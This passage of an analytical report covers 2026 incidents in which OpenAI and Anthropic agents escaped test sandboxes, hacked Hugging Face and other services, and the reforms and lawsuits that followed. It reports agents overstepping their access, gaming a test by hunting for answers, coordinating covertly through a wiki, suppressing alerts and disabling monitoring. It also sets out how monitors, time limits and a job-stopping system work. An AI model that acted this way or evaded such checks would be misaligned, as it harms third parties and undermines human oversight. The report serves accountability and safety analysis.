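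Steve Lipner, who now runs the industry group SAFECode, disagreed. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome, because a vendor only had to state that it followed the practices. His view carries some weight because he speaks for companies that had to sign the form, though companies that already meet a standard also have a reason to want it imposed on their competitors. The form's simplicity was also a weakness, since a signed statement would hardly have led anyone to a forgotten key from 2016. But one form covered the whole government, and Lipner warned that if every agency now writes its own requirements, vendors will spend time on paperwork instead of making their software more secure.

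## What did AI developers change after their agents broke out in 2026?

AI developers had safety rules before any of their agents broke into other people's computers, but the rules were voluntary. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the leading companies had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and set conditions under which they would halt development or release. The companies could rewrite these promises as they learned more.

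The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI would not release a model above the lower threshold, High, until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. A model above the higher threshold, Critical, also required safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders could reject its advice, much as Microsoft's executives could overrule a security advisor under the SDL.

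In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This exception applies when a company has the most reason to hurry.

Release dates also mattered a lot at OpenAI. Months before its agents first attacked anyone, two employees e-mailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the e-mails and describe them in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the employees they spoke to, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and OpenAI added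 no protections.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate the programs inside them. It left out some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to find out what the models could do.

The agents escaped, took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

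According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up only 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to exchange messages, so each could build on what the others had discovered. Most already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade them. Some agents refused to take part.

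OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious the agents' behaviour was, and the tests resumed. The agents regained internet access on 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had better monitors for its models but was not running them on these tests.

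OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done on the affected networks, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study why the agents had done it. METR and Redwood published their own report on 26 August, so outsiders have examined the incident much more closely than most of the reforms that followed.

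### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations without permission. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026). An outside company that ran tests for Anthropic had set up its test environment wrongly, which gave the models internet access. Like OpenAI's models, they were running without their usual protections against hacking.

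Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but the rate is probably low more because few runs had internet access than because the models behaved well. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests. It found 19 actions that broke the rules of the test, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to influence a person there. The Institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

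Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the breakouts on poor operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning". Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) explains the second fault as sticking to the belief that the environment was simulated, despite evidence that it was the live internet.

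Frenkel and colleagues report that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their most advanced AI left a test environment and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. They count about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, more than at any other developer. These counts alone don't show that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous, because OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and a company that searches its records harder will find more incidents.

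### The reforms, April to December 2026

Several of the reforms concern reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. If the software rewards an attempt that succeeded by cheating, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

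"Frontier models" in the table are a company's most advanced models. "Self-reported" means that the evidence is the company's own account.

| Date | Developer | Change | Cost | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security | Staff taken off products | Self-reported |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Paused RL training of its latest models meant for release for two weeks, and held its largest planned run for longer | Delayed research | Self-reported |
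| August | OpenAI | Extended monitoring to all RL training and tests in which its most capable models use tools | Computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses | METR and Redwood reviewed some safeguards |
| August | OpenAI | Moved a quarter of its production engineers to security | Staff taken off other work | One unnamed source |
| August | Anthropic | Halted outside hacking tests for several weeks and internal ones briefly; paused some RL environments | Delayed testing and training | Self-reported |
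| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Self-reported |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A delayed product | Self-reported |
| October | OpenAI | Resumed frontier training without live internet access | Not disclosed | Self-reported |
| November | OpenAI | Introduced Control Room, which can cut off a research job, and required a safety case for each job that uses agents | Slower releases | Self-reported |
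| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks | A delayed product | Self-reported |

Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, according to Nolan's article of 2 September, so Google, Meta and xAI had announced none by then. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, along with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier model development if necessary. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours.

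### OpenAI's first response

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August, when many jobs had not yet restarted. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

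The Hugging Face attack was only one reason for these measures. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's existing framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not any agent had escaped. The attack probably made OpenAI act sooner and more broadly, but we can't tell how much of the August pause Astra would have required anyway.

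OpenAI had written most of its original framework in December 2023 and now called it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It promised a new version covering training as well as release.

OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. It began rewarding them for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken or impossible, and built exercises to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. This addresses the cause of the July attack more directly than a stronger sandbox does. But it is hard to know whether models will apply what they learned in situations the exercises did not include, and OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on training alone to prevent harm.

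### How monitoring works

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but some activity went unmonitored, including the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

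The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes. If they find something suspicious, other models examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can read the full record to decide whether a person should intervene. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Nolan describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August rules left it to staff.

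The two time limits allow about an hour between a suspicious action and a stop. Slammer reached most of its victims in ten minutes, so an hour could be too long for a fast attack, but it would have been soon enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the incident's records through the new system. The system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

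This replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An incident the engineers had not seen before would be a better test.

### Anthropic's changes

For several weeks, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and it briefly stopped its own tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the tool Anthropic built before restarting the tests. If a model tries to escape a test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access, the tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

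Anthropic's tool stops the model first and lets a person investigate afterwards, whereas OpenAI's August rules let the activity continue for up to half an hour while staff investigated. Blocking first is safer if the tool detects the attempt, but every false alarm ends a legitimate task.

Anthropic also asked its outside testers to adopt common rules, which were to keep tests off the internet by default, check the set-up before each test, state exactly what the model may do and watch it in real time. Checking the set-up is the most relevant, because a wrong setting caused the three incidents.

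Anthropic paused only some of its training, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The pause applied to particular RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks. On 31 August, several were still paused, pending manual review or better detection tools. Mills and Sabin add that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed.

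Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, according to Nolan, so the transfer can't have begun as a response to the July disclosures. Anthropic listed it among its security improvements in August and may have expanded the work after the incidents, but it had already decided that security needed more people.

### The September escape

In September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened weeks after OpenAI announced its first reforms, so it tested both the stronger sandboxes and the monitoring.

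In August, OpenAI said that its new controls were designed so that one compromised program or service could not by itself give a model internet access. A month later, a single configuration error was enough to make the sandboxes fail. OpenAI had only started to introduce the controls in August, so they may not yet have protected this training run. They may also have been designed for cases where a model breaks into a program, and so have missed a program that people had set up wrongly.

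The monitoring worked much better than in July, when the first alarm came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. This time it flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI's engineers could not have prepared for this escape. It is still a single case, reported by OpenAI itself, and an escape that the monitors missed might never become public.

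OpenAI then paused more than it had in August, stopping both RL training of its frontier models and employees' use of them. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. After July, it had removed many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some, such as those to services that record measurements and check identities. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, said the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". Fixing only the flaw behind the September escape would therefore have left many others.

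OpenAI decided to train frontier models without live internet access. This is in line with Howard's advice at Microsoft to reduce the attack surface, since removing a connection also removes the need to patch it. However, OpenAI intends to keep the restriction only until it decides for itself that its safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors, which leaves open whether agents could find and exploit one with more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards and that they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

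The tests also helped people outside the company. The agents found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users still had the faulty one. The developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the problem.

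### Safety cases and a way to stop a job

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software gives the job no more output.

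The delay between the order and the refusal is at most 35 seconds. It occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid checking each of a huge number of requests with Control Room. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the few systems that run the models for all its research programs. Researchers write many such programs and change them constantly, so a check in each one would be much easier to leave out by mistake. If Control Room itself breaks down, the systems that run the models reject every request. By November this rule applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

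CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. It adds that the research program may keep running after a stop, although it can't get more output from the model. OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms.

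Each research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, the researchers might have to show that the sandbox has no internet connection, that the monitors are on and that someone can stop the job. Nobody had to write a safety case before restarting the tests in July, and doing so would have forced someone to notice that the monitors were off.

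Safety cases have the same weakness as the SDL's final review, since the company approves its own work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from training to internal use, and another before release. The company says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. It doesn't say how often the group or the committee has rejected a model.

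### What the reforms cost

Most of these reforms are costly in the sense used for Microsoft. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave to support this was an estimate that every 100 processors running monitored models require the equivalent of about 20 more for monitoring. The share varies a lot between jobs and applies only to monitored work, so monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the company's total computing.

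The figure for OpenAI's staff is less certain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed person who said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of the production engineers to security in August. Some of those engineers' security work may have had little to do with agents. Employees had complained for years that too many people inside OpenAI could see the details of its technology, and they worried about spies as well as escaped models.

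OpenAI now treats security sprints, periods of concentrated work on finding and fixing flaws, as a regular activity. On 2 November it announced that it was preparing another, with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, an earlier company-wide sprint grew into a permanent system, the Defense Factory, that investigates flaws, tests patches and then checks that they worked. The page also promotes the system to customers, so it is not a neutral account of how well the system performs.

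A delayed release is the easiest sacrifice for outsiders to see, though they can't check the reason for it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, and said its new requirements were slowing releases in general. This is a change from earlier in the year, when OpenAI put the release date first in its answer to the two employees.

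In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not decisions that each company makes as it goes along. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI has since added some, including training without the internet and Control Room. His first complaint still applied in December, because both companies chose when to pause and resume, though they had promised to let outside assessors in.

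In its latest delay, on 30 November, Anthropic put off its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for the company to hold back a product. Without it, though, the length of the delay depends on whether Amodei is satisfied.

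## How much of the AI developers' reform came from legal and political pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause and resume, but regulators were watching. California's AI safety law had been in force since January 2026. The European Union gained the power to enforce its own law on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By mid-November California was suing OpenAI.

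### The laws in force

Under California's law, SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and protect whistleblowers. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. These developers must also send the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.

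SB 53 is a compromise. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left both out of SB 53. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists amendments that weakened SB 53 further by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and lowering the top penalty, which had been $10 million. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators may get copies with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

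The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August the Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Office can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market in serious cases. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some news reports give €35 million, but that figure is for banned uses of AI. When these powers took effect, the unit responsible for them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

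### Which incidents did the companies report?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local (2026)). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody had died or been injured, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

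There is a sensible reason to exclude tests: developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and can't report every time they succeed. But that reason no longer applies once a model leaves the test and attacks a third party. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for better requirements within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so.

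The gap matters because SB 53 depends on reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks, letting the government check that evidence, and using the findings to write better laws. For the most serious incident so far, California had to rely on what OpenAI and the investigators it invited chose to publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

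European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI then sent the EU's AI Office a report on the Hugging Face attack, but filed none on two earlier incidents, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki and targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* suggests that OpenAI interpreted "serious incident" narrowly. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) links a report that the Commission was examining in early September to the wiki incident, but that report was probably the one about Hugging Face.

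Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered even that attack, because it exempts tests of models not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may escape the rules. The exemption does not cover real-world tests, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how this applies to a model that breaks out of a closed test. Herbosch seems to have the better case on the July attack, since only one of the two models OpenAI named was unreleased. It would be harder to apply the Act to an escape by an unreleased model alone.

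On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. In one set, it asked developers about security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. The AI Office sent a second set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

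### Investigations and an accord

By 9 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already made an agreement with his office as part of its change into a for-profit company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his subpoena for information to September, while another report dates it to October. Both may be right, since Bonta later referred to more than one subpoena.

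The effect of the Federal Trade Commission's investigation on the reforms is harder to determine. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which case the disclosure can't have prompted it. If the companies already knew about the investigation in July, they made even their earliest reforms with that knowledge.

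Political pressure took the form of a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has ruled on. It makes two legal claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains:

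- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer on the internet, and that the danger outweighs their social value.

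Neither claim requires an incident that meets SB 53's reporting threshold. The first resembles the FTC's case against Microsoft over Passport, because it depends on promises OpenAI had made. The company had said that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring. Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 cyberattacks, and the complaint's opening pages don't define a loss of control, but the number is far above the dozen or so incidents reporters had counted. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes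 this as an accusation of obstruction.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would owe much more if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Even so, the court order and the claim on profits are more likely than the penalties to change the company's behaviour.

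OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company had cooperated with Bonta's office. Other developers' agents did also escape, but that doesn't answer the first claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own promises were true.

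The suit may also have the unwelcome effect of making developers publish less about their own safety problems, unless the law requires them to, because what they publish can be used against them in court. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

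### The reforms against the dates

In this table, formal action means an investigation, a binding request or a lawsuit that was public at the time.

| Reform | Date | Formal action by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic begins moving 150 engineers to security | April | None |
| OpenAI restricts research jobs that use tools | July | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training and extends monitoring | By 18 August | None, though EU powers were in force |
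| Anthropic halts hacking tests and some training | August | None until the EU requests of 29 August |
| OpenAI adopts a framework for reporting incidents | 16 September | EU requests; California investigation |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 20 September | EU requests; California investigation |
| OpenAI trains without live internet; adds Control Room and safety cases | October to November | FTC investigation and California subpoena as well |
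| OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | 16 November | The same; California sued that day |
| Anthropic delays its newest model | 30 November | EU requests; FTC investigation |

The first four reforms came before, or nearly before, any public formal action. They include OpenAI's two-week training pause and its expensive monitoring, so a regulator did not have to open a case before a developer would accept delay and expense. But the companies were already under legal pressure in those weeks. They had known for two years that the EU's powers were coming, and a developer whose agents have just broken into another company can expect a lawsuit.

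OpenAI and Anthropic made the remaining reforms while at least one formal action was open, but the action didn't necessarily cause them. OpenAI had an obvious reason for its second pause, since a model had just escaped again, and Anthropic delayed its model although California had sued only OpenAI. The law alone can't explain which companies stopped, because SB 53 and the AI Act also apply to Google, Meta and xAI, none of which had announced a training pause by early September.

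OpenAI linked two of its reforms to obligations it had taken on voluntarily. In August it was following its own Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards for Astra. In November it said its agreements with outside assessors supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal models, records and staff. The idea addressed a clear weakness in the summer's investigations. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the researchers had also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

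On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match him. Legal pressure may have helped, since the EU had asked developers about outside evaluations two weeks earlier and Bonta's investigation was already open. But the immediate cause of Altman's promise was his rival's promise.

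The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are more modest:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
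| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the clearest terms for publication. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, and they would then know that something is missing, though not what it is.

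Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the takeover of the German wiki, complained that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's employees use (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

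Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. They have reason to resent the company, but they also know how it deals with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. California's lawsuit can't have prompted those talks, because they were under way before OpenAI signed the agreements and the suit was filed on the day it signed.

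OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a trial, but Altman had already set a standard by promising assessors the same access as an employee, which includes reading Slack.

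ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said only that the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, where it had accepted "independent assessments of our safety controls". That commitment is looser than Altman's pledge, because a company can meet it without giving anyone free access to its offices. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge.

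### Telling the victims

OpenAI was slower to tell outsiders about its agents than to restrict them. Hugging Face had to discover the July attack for itself. The public did not learn until early September that agents had used the German wiki DseWiki as a notice board from 11 May to 2 July. Von Arx and three other researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

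On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems in May, allegedly trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the attempted attack.

The complaint also says that in June OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days for reports to the state. An inquiry followed in Australia, and OpenAI later sent notices to more than 100 organisations.

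OpenAI announced its new incident-reporting framework and disclosed more cases on 16 September, five days after the RubyGems revelation. By then the Commission had warned developers to take incident reports seriously, and Bonta was investigating. Outside researchers were also finding incidents, so OpenAI could expect that any it kept quiet would come out anyway. The dates don't show how much each pressure contributed, but reporting improved only after all of them had begun.

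California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but SB 53 does not require an AI developer to tell the people its agents have attacked. Developers report to the state under SB 53 and to the AI Office under the EU's rules. The owner of a small website, without security staff like Hugging Face's, may never learn what happened unless the developer decides to tell them.

### Why the developers asked for regulation

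OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. On 22 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, and to protect their own systems better throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal, but it confuses the two bills by saying that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024. Diario TI more carefully describes a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom warned about conflicting state rules without naming SB 53. On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters.

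Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a bill that Anthropic wrote and shared privately with members of Congress. The draft would cover only companies that make very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

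Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could request the block, from a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

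On a generous reading, the companies want rules because a law would bind all of them at once, so none would bear the expense of safety alone. A developer that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't, which is why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or abandoned similar promises.

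Sceptics can point out that OpenAI asked for a monitoring rule only after it had already introduced monitoring, so the rule would burden its rivals more than OpenAI. Anthropic's draft would replace some state rules with a federal regime that could rarely block a model. No incident disclosed so far came near the draft's thresholds, though these apply to the risk a model poses rather than the damage it has already done.

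The details support both readings. OpenAI's proposal would have applied to its own tests in July, when its better monitors were off, and Anthropic's would make outside evaluation compulsory, which SB 53 does not. Neither company would have gained much from these clauses if it only wanted to look responsible. But both also had a strong interest in shaping rules that now seemed likely, and the override of state laws is the clearest sign of it. In 2024 OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch, and by November 2026 it was setting up limited versions of both.

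### Congress after the elections

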